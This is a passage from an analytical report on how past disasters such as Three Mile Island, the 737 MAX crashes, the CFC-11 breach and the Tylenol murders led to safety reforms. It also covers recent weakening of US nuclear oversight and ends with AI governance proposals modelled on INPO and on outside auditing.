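The United States and Russia would probably have stayed out of a treaty that included the Swiss amendment. Their absence would have left out a large share of the world's reactors, and the members had no equivalent of the Montreal Protocol's trade limits to bring them in. But a weak rule for everyone was not the only choice. A group of willing countries could go further without waiting for the rest, as the European Union did in July 2014 when it adopted a binding directive with much the same objective as the amendment.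 Even that directive required only "reasonably practicable" improvements at existing plants, which suggests that the cost of refitting old reactors limited what governments would accept in Europe as well.

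## Which reforms lasted and which were weakened

Most of the eight reforms remain in force, but some have weakened. American nuclear regulation has changed more since 2025 than in any period since the aftermath of Three Mile Island.

### What makes a reform last

In *Reforms at Risk*, the political scientist Eric Patashnik follows several major American reforms after Congress passed them, including airline deregulation and changes to taxes and farm subsidies. He argues that a reform lasts when it breaks up the arrangements it replaced and creates groups and investments that depend on the new ones. Airline deregulation did both. Congress abolished the board that had controlled fares, and airlines then spent heavily on hub airports that made sense only if they could choose their own routes. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but did not stop Congress from opening new ones, and Congress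 later did so.

Kelman (2008) points out that these reforms served the general public and had no powerful interest groups behind them. Safety rules often have the same weakness, because people seldom know that a rule has saved their lives.

Several of the eight reforms fit Patashnik's argument well. Pilots who report to NASA gain protection from penalties. Drug companies bought sealing machines and wanted one national rule. Chemical companies that invested in substitutes for CFCs would lose money if customers went back to CFCs. An anesthesiologist who stopped using a standard monitor would have trouble defending a lawsuit. The argument fits the hotline and the conventions on nuclear accidents less well, since few people have a stake in them. They have probably lasted because governments give up so little by keeping them.

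A reform can also weaken while the law stays the same. The government may pay for fewer inspections, hand the work to the companies it regulates, or stop examining the information it collects. Outsiders may not notice these changes until an accident happens. Repeal is easier to notice because an agency usually has to announce it and invite objections.

### American nuclear regulation since 2025

On May 23, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (Federal Register, 2025), gives the agency at most 18 months to decide on an application to build and operate a new reactor, and at most a year to decide whether an existing one may keep running. Caps on the hourly fees the NRC charges applicants are meant to enforce these deadlines.

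Trump also ordered staff cuts but allowed licensing teams to grow. He dismissed Christopher Hanson, one of the five commissioners, in June 2025, and another commissioner, Annie Caputo, resigned that summer. The Financial Times reported in September that almost 200 employees had left since January and that acting officials held nearly half the senior posts.

By May 2026 the NRC had finished five of 27 planned rules, according to the trade magazine POWER (2026), and its chairman, Ho Nieh, conceded that some would miss the November deadline. One rule set expiry dates for certain older regulations. A requirement to assess whether new reactors could withstand an aircraft impact will lapse in April 2027 unless the NRC extends it, according to Nuclear News' *NRC moves forward with sunset of aircraft impact assessment rule* (2026). Public objections delayed that change but did not stop it. Another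 rule, in effect since May 15, 2026, loosened the procedure for the hearings the NRC must hold before licensing a reactor.

The reformers' case starts with how few reactors the country has built since 1978. Between 1954 and 1978 the government authorized 133 reactors that companies went on to complete. Of those the NRC has authorized since, only two have entered commercial operation. The order attributes this to the NRC's slow reviews, hourly fees and habit of guarding against tiny risks while ignoring the pollution from other fuels. The last complaint is serious because coal causes deaths.

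The NRC authorized more reactors than companies finished, which casts doubt on the idea that licensing was the main obstacle. The two finished reactors, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, received their licenses in 2012 and took more than 11 years to build. But regulation can raise the cost of construction as well as delay its start, so the NRC may still be partly to blame. The agency has also shown that it can work faster. It finished one license renewal in less than 12 months and granted a construction permit for a commercial advanced reactor, the first such permit in decades.

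The NRC has long expected plants to keep radiation doses below the legal limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle that predates Three Mile Island and is now disputed. In Federal News Network's interview *NRC seeks ‘clarity’ in revisiting decades-old radiation policies* (2026), Nieh compared the principle to telling drivers on a road with a 55 mph limit to go as slowly as reasonably achievable. The NRC has proposed to drop the principle and leave the limits unchanged. It already left the phrase out of an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors that it approved in March 2026 (Campbell 2026, *Navigating Nuclear*).

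Nieh is right that the principle is vague. But it is based on the assumption that even small doses do some harm, which Linus Pauling and the defenders of nuclear testing disagreed about. Nieh said the science is still unsettled and that the rule is not meant to resolve the question. If small doses are harmful, plants that stop trying to reduce them will cause some additional illness without breaking any limit.

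Critics worry more about the speed of the changes and the NRC's independence. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026) objects to the administration's growing interference in the NRC's safety standards. In ACRS's *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), the NRC's outside experts generally supported a 553-page proposal of July 2026 that combines 17 changes, but warned that its breadth and speed could leave gaps.

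For example, the draft guidance told applicants how to estimate the harm from a severe accident at a proposed site, but it did not make clear whether they had to consider a sudden rise in power with no emergency shutdown. In some very small reactors, the experts wrote, such an accident could be much worse than a loss of cooling. The NRC could still correct the guidance before making the rule final, which Nieh expected around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

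### What has happened to the safeguards of 1979

The NRC has kept its resident inspectors. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026), its staff proposed a large cut in other inspections but assumed from the start that every existing plant would keep at least two residents. They had not yet decided whether new kinds of reactor would have any. The residents will also take over some work from visiting specialists. Seven resident offices were less than 90% staffed in 2025, an improvement on earlier years, according to the NRC.

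Emergency planning has fared worse. The requirements for existing plants remain, but the staff proposed to reduce inspections of emergency preparedness at a typical site from 144 hours a year to 63, and to evaluate drills every two years instead of every year. The July proposal would also change some of the requirements.

In total, the staff's plan would cut routine inspections from 2,018 hours a year to 1,245, or 38%. The commissioners approved it on March 25, 2026, with changes that Herrera (2026), in *Staff Requirements*, recorded. They kept a team inspection that the staff had wanted to drop, which checks how plants find and fix their own problems, though they made it smaller and less frequent. They also decided that a 175-hour engineering inspection should take place every three years, not annually as the staff had proposed. That comes to

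175 / 3 = 58 hours a year

compared with an average of 280 before, a reduction of almost 80%. The commissioners also suspended a planned review of how well the previous engineering inspections had worked, and asked for a review of the new ones two years after they begin.

The argument for fewer inspections is that plants have become safer. Precursors, in the engineers' sense, fell by about 60% over 25 years, and reactors now shut down unexpectedly about half as often as in the early 2000s. Nuclear Engineering International reports that 90 of 95 reactors were in the NRC's highest performance category for 2025. These improvements happened under the old level of inspection, so they don't show how plants will perform with much less. The NRC staff acknowledged that it could not calculate how many inspection hours are enough. It also listed drawbacks of its plan, including hidden faults that inspectors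 might miss and later detection of early signs of declining safety. An NRC employee told CNN that the agency had found problems the plants did not find.

Two details are troubling given past accidents. The staff recommended spending less time on checks for acid corrosion, which almost ate through the reactor lid at Davis-Besse in 2002. Inspectors will also record fewer minor problems in public reports. They will still record a mistake that shuts down a reactor, but generally not one that might make the plant less reliable in the future. The company must correct the mistake either way, but engineers at other plants will have less chance to learn from it if it goes unrecorded.

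The rule of November 2026 concerns the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the outside experts who wrote the July letter. Congress established the committee in 1957, before the Three Mile Island accident. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), the rule confines the committee to the reviews that the NRC thinks the law requires and to safety issues that are "novel or noteworthy". The committee will no longer review license renewals or regularly assess the NRC's safety research unless the commissioners ask it to. The rule takes effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant objections by December 17, 2026.

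One of the powers the new rule removes dates from after the accident. The NRC gave the committee the right to propose a rule and receive an answer within 90 days. The President's Commission had recommended a stronger power, to start the rulemaking process when the committee found a safety problem common to many plants.

The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the change, and reviews of novel designs will continue. But the NRC expects to save only about $390,000 a year, which is a weak reason to give up an independent check on older plants and the agency's research.

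Patashnik's argument helps explain why the 1979 safeguards were vulnerable. Companies with existing reactors had reason to support strict oversight, since an accident anywhere could close their plants. But companies that want to build new reactors pay for long reviews before they earn anything. Their influence has grown with demand for electricity, which Nieh attributes partly to data centers. Congress had already moved in this direction with the ADVANCE Act of 2024, so a later president could not undo all the changes by withdrawing Trump's order.

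The NRC is also handing some security testing to plant owners. After the September 11 attacks, Congress required regular mock assaults on nuclear plants to test their guards. The NRC will stop leading these exercises by 2028, and plant owners will run them while NRC staff observe, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). Aviation shows the risks of this kind of delegation.

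### The 737 MAX

The FAA has never had enough engineers to examine every part of a new airliner, so it has long allowed manufacturers' employees to approve some of the work on its behalf. These employees understand the design better than most regulators could. From 2009 Boeing selected them itself, under FAA supervision, which left them dependent on the company whose work they were checking.

When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, it added software that could push the nose down automatically. The software relied on one sensor, although the plane had two. Boeing later made the software much more powerful, but some FAA officials responsible for pilot training did not know this when they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual. A House committee concluded in 2020 that the FAA had weakened its oversight by delegating too much.

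On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia triggered software that moved the plane's tail. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the motors moving it, and they landed safely. The crew's written report left out the most important details. A different crew flew the same plane the next day and crashed, killing all 189 people aboard.

The FAA then estimated that the fault, if left uncorrected, could cause 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. If the planes flew for 45 years, that would be one every three years. The agency reminded pilots how to respond but let the planes keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed for the same reason, bringing the total deaths to 346.

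Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The law requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, lets the FAA approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf, and forbids companies to pressure those employees. It kept the system of delegating work to them, which the FAA could not have replaced without hiring many more specialists.

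The law also did not prevent poor work in Boeing's factories. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not put back four bolts. Nobody died. The FAA limited production and sent more inspectors. In September 2025 it again allowed Boeing to issue final safety certificates for some new planes, which the company had not been allowed to do since the crashes. The FAA and Boeing now issue the certificates in alternate weeks, so the agency can compare its own inspections with the company's.

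### The collision over Washington

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Eagle jet collided near Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The jet was landing on a runway whose approach crossed a helicopter route along the Potomac River. At one point on the route, a helicopter flying at the maximum altitude of 200 feet could pass as little as 75 feet below a landing plane.

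The FAA already had the data to recognize the danger. Between October 2021 and December 2024, there were 15,214 occasions on which a helicopter and an airliner near the airport came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. Airliners made 944,179 takeoffs and landings there in the same period, so this happened about once for every

944,179 / 15,214 = 62

of them. In 85 cases the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Local controllers had also raised concerns about the helicopter routes.

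The NTSB completed its investigation in January 2026. It blamed the FAA for putting the helicopter route so close to the approach, for not regularly reviewing the route or the available data, and for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other. It also cited the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet. The crew had told the tower they could see the jet, but they were probably looking at a different plane.

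Pilots had relied on the same method over the Grand Canyon in 1956. Nobody had repealed the reforms that followed, and aviation's reporting systems still worked. But no one at the FAA who could move the route treated the accumulating close calls as a reason to move it. The agency closed that part of the route within two months of the accident, which suggests it could have done so earlier.

The NTSB made 50 recommendations. One of the most important was to equip aircraft to receive the position signals that other aircraft broadcast, which could have given the jet's pilots almost a minute's warning. The Senate passed the ROTOR Act, which would require this, in December 2025. In February 2026 a majority of the House voted for the bill, but it fell short of the two-thirds that the procedure required. The Pentagon had withdrawn its support shortly before the vote, and House committee leaders preferred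 their own bill, the ALERT Act.

### A breach of the ozone treaty

Companies broke the rules of one of the eight reforms, the Montreal Protocol, and governments later repaired it. The protocol required all countries to stop making CFC-11 for foams and refrigerators by 2010. In May 2018, Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 metric tons after 2012.

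The amount of CFC-11 in the atmosphere was still falling, so the violation showed up as a slower decline. The atmosphere held roughly 5.4 million tons, and because CFC-11 lasts about 52 years on average, about 104,000 tons broke down each year. With annual emissions of 54,000 tons, the total would fall by 50,000 tons a year, and with emissions of 67,000 tons, by only 37,000. The measured slowdown was larger than this, probably because winds had changed too, so Montzka's team had to separate the effect of the winds from that of the emissions.

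Air samples could also show where some of the gas came from. Stations on Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan recorded high levels when the wind blew from eastern China. Matthew Rigby and colleagues traced the air back to its source with weather models and reported in 2019 that emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tons a year. This rise, mostly from the provinces of Shandong and Hebei, accounted for at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

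The Chinese government inspected foam companies and destroyed illegal production equipment. By 2019 global emissions had fallen to about 52,000 tons, close to the level before the increase, and emissions from eastern China had dropped too. The timing suggests that enforcement worked, although publicity may have frightened some producers into stopping.

The treaty's reporting system missed the breach because governments report their own production, and their figures do not include illegal factories. Scientists found it because they had kept measuring the chemical after its production was supposed to have stopped. They could not locate the rest of the increase as confidently, because many regions had no monitoring station nearby.

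### The agreements of 1963 today

In 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to supplement the hotline with Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow. The hotline is for leaders in a crisis, while the centers exchange routine messages, such as advance notice of missile launches. Both channels continued after the Soviet Union dissolved.

Many of the centers' messages concerned New START, the 2010 treaty that limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep announcing missile launches under an older agreement. In September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe the limits for another year. Trump said this sounded like a good idea, but the two governments made no formal agreement. New START expired on February 5, 2026, leaving no treaty limits on the two largest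 nuclear arsenals.

The ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere has held, but the restraint on underground testing has weakened. Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in 2023. On October 30, 2025, Trump announced he had ordered nuclear testing to resume "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary, Chris Wright, said a few days later that the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions. Putin nonetheless told officials to draw up proposals for possible Russian tests. In February 2026 an American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear test in 2020, which China denied.

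The 1963 treaty still allows underground tests, but it has no expiry date, so a government that wanted to test in the atmosphere again would have to give three months' notice and withdraw openly. New START, by contrast, ended because the two governments did not replace it.

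## What the successful responses had in common

The eight reforms began in different circumstances. The table below rates the cases on eight features that might explain why a warning led to reform. The ratings are judgments about conditions when governments or professional bodies adopted the main reform, except in the last column, which covers the years since. "Few actors" means that few parties had to agree to the reform, even if many then had to obey it.

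| Case | Visible harm | Clear attribution | Fix already known | Cost, and who paid | Existing institution | Industry interest in reform | Few actors | Flow of safety data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Titanic* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Modest; shipowners | Partly | Partly | No | Partly |
| Agreements of 1963 | Partly | Partly | Yes | Low; governments | Partly | No | Yes | Yes |
| Aviation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moderate; airlines and taxpayers | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
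| Three Mile Island | Partly | Yes | Partly | High; utilities and their customers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Tylenol | Yes | Yes | Yes | Low; manufacturers | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anesthesia | Partly | Partly | Yes | Modest; hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ozone hole | No | No | Partly | High; makers and users of CFCs | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Chernobyl | Yes | Partly | Yes | Low for the treaties, high for the refit; governments | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |

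No feature has a "yes" in all eight cases, and only aviation has a "yes" for every feature. The two features that never have a "no" are a fix that somebody already knew and an institution that already existed.

### The doubtful entries

Harm was hard to rate when people could see the danger but not the injuries. AI Impacts rates the harm from Three Mile Island as "too small to measure", but the ruined reactor and partial evacuation were obvious, so the entry is "partly". AI Impacts calls the harm from the ozone hole significant, citing a United Nations estimate that losing 10% of the ozone layer would cause 4,500 more melanomas and 300,000 more cases of other skin cancers. But that is a forecast, and in 1987 nobody could name a victim. Fallout visibly injured people near Bikini, while children elsewhere absorbed strontium-90 without visible injury. Many people died under anesthesia, but their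 deaths attracted little attention until a television program presented them together.

Investigators can settle one question about the cause of a disaster and leave another open. In the Tylenol case, they knew how the poison had reached the capsules but not who had put it there, and knowing how was enough to design a seal. The source of the Chernobyl cloud was soon beyond doubt, but the official explanation of the explosion was wrong for years. The investigators of the Flight 514 crash agreed on what had happened but not on the probable cause.

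In two cases, people knew only part of the fix. After Three Mile Island, regulators needed a long list of changes that nobody had drawn up in advance. In 1987, companies could replace CFCs in spray cans but not yet in most refrigerators.

The entries on industry are the most open to argument. Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* notes that DuPont's representatives told Congress in 1987 that the science was not yet conclusive, although popular accounts say the company supported the protocol because it had profitable substitutes ready. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2010), the American negotiator Richard Benedick used a workshop in Leesburg, Virginia, to persuade skeptical companies that the threat was real. Some of the industry's interest in reform therefore came from the government's preparation. In 1963, the closest equivalent to an industry was the weapons laboratories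 and the military, which wanted to keep testing and accepted the treaty because they could continue underground. After Three Mile Island, the utilities set up their own inspectors but resented many of the government's new requirements.

Fewer parties have to agree to a reform when a national regulator can impose it. The FDA could bind every drug company with one rule, whereas the Chernobyl conventions needed the consent of each government that joined.

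The last column may confuse cause and effect. Joseph Farman's ozone readings and the insurers' files on anesthesia existed before the reforms and helped bring them about. In aviation and nuclear power, much of the data came from systems that the reforms created.

High cost did not prevent reform after Three Mile Island or the discovery of the ozone hole. The losses that those paying for reform expected without it seem to have mattered more, since utilities feared for their plants and drug companies for their sales.

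### Two published lists of conditions

A newsletter essay about AI warning shots gives five conditions under which such events lead to international agreements: an existing institution with technical expertise, clear attribution, harm that crosses borders, political alignment, and solutions ready to use. The list draws heavily on the work of the political scientist John Kingdon, who argued that policy changes when a recognized problem, a workable solution and favorable politics coincide.

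The Montreal Protocol is the clearest exception on attribution, because governments signed it before the cause of the ozone hole was established. Benedick (2005) told a Senate committee that during the negotiations most scientists considered the hole an anomaly that might not have a human cause. The models predicted no global ozone loss at existing emissions for at least 20 years, and the few measurements of ultraviolet light at the ground showed a decrease. Benedick dates the proof against CFCs to March 1988, six months after the signing, and says governments then moved quickly to strengthen the treaty. So attribution probably affected how strict the treaty became more than whether governments signed it.

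The 1914 convention is an exception because no permanent international shipping body existed to draft it or maintain it later. Governments still reached an agreement after Britain invited delegates to London, which shows that they can do so without a permanent body. The convention had little effect, but the war is enough to explain that, so it is unclear from this case whether such a body would have helped.

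Three Mile Island did no harm across borders and still transformed an industry. Reform therefore does not require cross-border harm, as the Tylenol and anesthesia cases also show. This is consistent with the essay, which uses the accident to explain why a purely domestic disaster produced no treaty.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a study for the British policy institute Chatham House, look at how a crisis might lead to international rules. The chapter on past crises from Chatham House names four factors:

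- *Framing* is whether people see the event as an isolated failure or as part of a larger threat.
- *Authority* is whether someone whom others accept as legitimate can decide quickly and get past the usual vetoes.
- *Institutional pathways* are the laws, forums and procedures that turn a decision into action.
- *Incentives* are whether enough of the important actors gain from keeping the reform.

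The Tylenol case met all four conditions. The FDA had the legal power to act and a procedure for using it, the public was frightened, and the industry wanted a national rule. Other cases fit less well. No one had authority over American anesthesiologists, who adopted their standards voluntarily. In aviation, the reforms of the 1970s divided authority by separating crash investigation and confidential reporting from the regulator. Concentrated authority may help in writing a rule quickly, but it can make it harder to find out what went wrong.

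Framing fits the ozone treaty poorly if Benedick was right that delegates did not discuss the ozone hole. According to the Chatham House chapter, lasting solutions are also more likely when harm affects all the major powers equally. Chernobyl hurt the Soviet Union far more than any other major power, yet governments drafted two treaties that summer.

Political alignment and incentives are difficult to test. Historians now list the reasons Khrushchev accepted a limited test ban in 1963, but early that year an observer could have given good reasons for him to keep refusing one. If analysts recognize alignment only after governments have agreed, it cannot help anyone predict an agreement. Institutions and solutions are easier to check in advance, and the comparison supports them better than the other conditions.

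### Three weaker responses

In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment, infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. Chatham House puts the cost at about £92 million for Britain's National Health Service and $8 billion worldwide. The attackers had exploited a known software flaw, and a researcher stopped the spread that evening by buying a web address the program was designed to check. Britain centralized its response to cyberattacks afterward, but little international regulation followed, even though the harm was visible and the fix was simple. Chatham House attributes this to the lack of an international body with jurisdiction or a prepared procedure. That is plausible, but governments that use such weapons also had little reason to want strict rules.

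The World Health Organization (WHO) already existed when COVID-19 emerged, and it declared an emergency in January 2020, but it could not make governments act together. China sealed off communities while Sweden relied mainly on voluntary measures. The official death toll is more than 7 million, and estimates of total excess deaths range from 19.2 million to 36.3 million. Chatham House blames the weakness of the WHO, distrust of experts, competition for vaccines, and the dispute over where the virus came from. Governments revised the international health regulations in 2024 and adopted a pandemic agreement in 2025, so Chatham House's conclusion that the pandemic produced "little or no" durable international architecture is slightly too harsh. But the agreement took more than three years to negotiate, and important parts of it are not binding.

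Fukushima is the most useful comparison because it closely resembles Chernobyl. Both accidents received the highest rating on the international scale, and the same agency convened governments after each. But the 1986 treaties required little of governments, whereas the main proposals after Fukushima were intrusive or expensive, and governments settled for voluntary measures. This suggests that what a reform requires can matter as much as the accident that prompted it. The comparison is imperfect because governments in 2011 already had the treaties they had lacked in 1986.

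### Why eleven cases cannot settle the question

A condition is *necessary* if reform never succeeds without it, and *sufficient* if reform always follows when it is present. A counterexample among the eight successes and three weaker responses would refute a claim of either kind, but finding none would not prove the claim.

The main difficulty is that the eight cases were chosen because they succeeded. Geddes (1990), in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, warns that studying only successes supplies "only half the information needed". For example, scholars had noticed that Taiwan, South Korea, Singapore, Brazil and Mexico all grew quickly while their governments restrained labor unions, and some concluded that restraining unions helped growth. Geddes scored developing countries from 1 to 4 on labor repression and compared the scores with economic growth from 1960 to 1982.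 Within East Asia, repression accounted statistically for 56% of the variation in growth. In a much broader sample, slow-growing countries had repressed unions just as often as fast-growing ones, and repression accounted for 7% of the variation, with a slightly negative relationship.

Having a regulator and an available remedy was not enough to ensure adequate reform. The NRC existed in 1977, when a valve stuck at Davis-Besse, and the FAA existed in October 1974, when a United crew narrowly missed Mount Weather. Better instructions for operators and clearer instructions for pilots were within reach, but neither event led to adequate reform.

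Choosing cases by their outcome is still useful for some purposes. *Paired comparison and theory development*, an article from 2014, argues that political scientists should reconsider the rule against it. A single success that lacked a supposedly necessary condition is enough to show that the condition isn't necessary. The Montreal Protocol, for example, refutes the claim that governments must fully establish the cause of a problem before they sign an agreement to address it.

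Confirming a necessary condition is much harder. Suppose that all eight cases had shared some feature and were a random sample of successful responses. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, nearly a third of all successes could still lack the feature, since

(1 − 0.31)^8 = 5%

And nobody chose these eight at random.

Combinations make matters worse. Eight features that are each either present or absent can combine in

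2^8 = 256

ways, and eleven cases can illustrate at most eleven of them. Whoever fills in the table also knows how each case ended, which makes it tempting to turn a "partly" into a "yes".

### Repeated events and the size of the harm

The event that led to reform was often not the first of its kind. Relief valves had stuck open before Three Mile Island, an earlier accident at Leningrad had shown part of what went wrong at Chernobyl, and anesthesiologists had lost patients to disconnected hoses for decades. Fallout had injured people nine years before the test ban. The Tylenol murders are the main exception, since such killings had been very rare, but regulators still finalized the rules on capsules only after more deaths.

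Chance explains part of this pattern. If minor failures outnumber serious ones nine to one and happen in random order, the chance that the first failure is a serious one is only 1 in 10. Most disasters would then have precursors even if everybody involved were reasonably careful. The pattern also omits warnings that people acted on well enough to prevent a disaster. Notably, only a handful of engineers, pilots and officials learned of the stuck valves and the near-miss with the mountain, while the later accidents were front-page news.

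In these cases, worse disasters did not reliably produce stronger reforms. Seven deaths led to a federal packaging rule in five weeks, and an accident with no detectable deaths led to an overhaul of American nuclear regulation. Thousands of anesthesia deaths a year had no comparable effect until the 1980s. In *Recalibrating risk*, the conclusion to a book on oil spills, nuclear accidents and financial crashes, Balleisen, Bennear and colleagues (2017) suggest that mass shootings in the United States and Hurricanes Katrina and Sandy may have produced no significant change in regulation. They also cite a major reform that no crisis preceded, the 1990 American program against acid rain.

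The best systematic evidence comes from natural disasters. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change for improved disaster risk reduction* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared 85 countries whose governments had rated their own progress on 22 disaster policies on a scale of 1 to 5. It tested whether a country's average score improved more between 2007–2011 and 2011–2015 if its disasters in the first period had been more frequent or severe than its long-term average. Disaster frequency, deaths, economic losses and the number of people affected all failed to predict improvement. The relationship was very weak and, if anything, slightly negative. Chile and Japan both suffered losses far above their averages. Chile's score rose by 0.85, the second-largest increase of any country, while Japan's did not change, despite the 2011 tsunami.

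These results have limits. Governments graded themselves, and the scores missed some real reforms, including Japan's new nuclear regulator. Severity was relative to each country, so Australia counted as badly hit with 21 deaths and Canada as lightly hit with 15. The findings also may not carry over to technological accidents, because a flood has no manufacturer to regulate. Still, the results are a good reason to doubt that more deaths would reliably bring more reform.

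Wiener (2014), in slides for a conference on risk regulation, offers a better explanation of why some events cause more alarm than others. People react to an event relative to the risk they are used to, so surprises alarm them more, and a safer society may find the same accident more scandalous. People also react more strongly when they can identify a victim or villain. This would explain why poisoned painkillers caused more alarm than routine deaths in operating rooms. It also explains why public alarm is a poor guide to which danger is largest.

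### Fixing one fault and finding the next

Lifeboats for everyone, sealed bottles and redesigned control rods at Chernobyl-type reactors each corrected a particular fault. Other reforms created a lasting way to find faults, such as independent crash investigation, confidential reporting, INPO inspections and the study of closed malpractice claims.

A specific fix is quicker to adopt, and researchers can judge it more easily because they know which accidents it should prevent. But it deals only with the danger its designers had in mind. Sealed packages did not stop the poisonings of 1986. The first ground-proximity warning system could not detect a steep mountain ahead. On the *Eastland*, extra lifeboats probably made a different kind of accident more likely.

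Systems for finding faults can deal with dangers nobody foresaw, but they prevent harm only if somebody acts on what they find, as the collision over Washington showed. Their benefits are also harder to demonstrate. When an agency cuts inspection hours, it can see the saving in its next budget but not the faults that its inspectors missed as a result.

The ozone agreements combined both kinds of reform, and the system for learning came first. *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*, from the Canadian environmental institute IISD, reports that many people were disappointed with the Vienna Convention of 1985 because it contained no controls. Two years later the Montreal Protocol added controls that members could tighten as the evidence changed, and The Foreign Service Journal considers this flexibility perhaps the protocol's greatest strength. Aviation reached a similar combination in the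 opposite order. Airliners already carried a warning device when the investigation of the Cali crash led to a better version of it.

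## How AI governance proposals use these precedents

Writers on AI governance have borrowed from most of the eight cases, especially from nuclear history. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from that history. Proposals usually copy what an institution does, such as inspecting companies or collecting reports, but are often vaguer about what made companies and governments take part.

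### An inspection body on INPO's model

David Victor, a professor of public policy at UC San Diego, argued in the Los Angeles Times in September 2026 that AI companies should copy the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), on whose advisory board he sits. He divides regulation into two jobs, learning about new risks and imposing binding rules with penalties, and INPO does the first. Victor wants the big AI companies to form a consortium that would do the same, starting with a few firms in the United States.

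INPO's inspection teams include experts on loan from other power companies. Victor expects few AI companies to lend key employees or risk their trade secrets, so his consortium would have to hire its own engineers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed "embedded evaluators" who would examine risks from inside a company. Victor considers them only a partial copy of INPO because they would lack the independence he thinks they need.

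In the KPBS interview *What can nuclear power's past tell us about AI safety?*, Victor described another limit. INPO deals with the risks of operating a technology, but some AI risks come from inventing one, and he would look to other fields for those.

In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organizational disasters at the University of Bath, similarly proposes that rival companies evaluate each other's models before release. He concedes that this could turn into a cartel or a publicity exercise, and thinks it can work only with public authority behind it. The danger of a cartel is greater than it was in nuclear power because AI companies compete directly, whereas most American utilities in 1979 were regional monopolies and would not have lost customers by warning another utility about a faulty valve.

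The AI industry has built a few parts of a system like that of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). The Frontier Model Forum, which four AI companies founded in 2023, helps its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of tests they had run on each other's models. Neither company watched the other's employees at work or questioned their managers, as INPO's inspectors do at nuclear plants.

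### Why companies joined INPO

INPO depended on government pressure as well as executives' cooperation, though some accounts present it as a product of goodwill. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits chief executives' participation and private peer review, and explicitly denies that federal authority or costly penalties were responsible. But at Peach Bottom, executives resisted INPO's criticism until the NRC shut the plant. Victor himself told KPBS that almost every successful case of self-regulation had a government ready to step in.

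The blogger Jack Devanney offers a less flattering explanation, based on insurance. Under the Price-Anderson Act, reactor owners share the cost of a large accident at any plant, and Devanney says a plant outside INPO would find it nearly impossible to get insurance. Insurance better explains why companies stayed in INPO than why they joined. In 1979 an owner could owe at most $5 million per reactor for someone else's accident, about the cost of ten days of replacement electricity for the Three Mile Island reactor. When the utilities founded INPO, they had more to fear from the closure of their own plants. Congress raised the limit to $63 million in 1988.

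New nuclear companies without plants have less to lose than established operators. *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (Camacho, 2026) reports that several reactor start-ups are reluctant to join INPO. Only one of nine had signed up, according to Futurism's *There's a Glaring Safety Problem With Nuclear Energy Startups*, although every earlier operator had joined. An AI consortium would face the same problem whenever a new company caught up with its members. Victor gives this as a reason to start the consortium soon, while there are few firms.

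### Outside auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), the most detailed of these proposals, borrows more from accounting than from nuclear power. It proposes that independent experts use confidential information to check AI companies' safety and security claims. The auditors would examine the whole organization, including models it uses only internally, and not just its products.

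Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which describes the best of current practice, as a minimum, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so an audit cannot currently rule out that a company has deceived its auditors.

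The plan differs from INPO's practice in two ways. INPO keeps its evaluations secret, whereas these auditors would publish at least a summary of theirs. INPO visits a plant about every two years, but an AI company can change its system at any time, so an audit can become misleading within days or weeks. Brundage and colleagues would therefore attach conditions to each finding, and the finding would lapse when those conditions no longer held.

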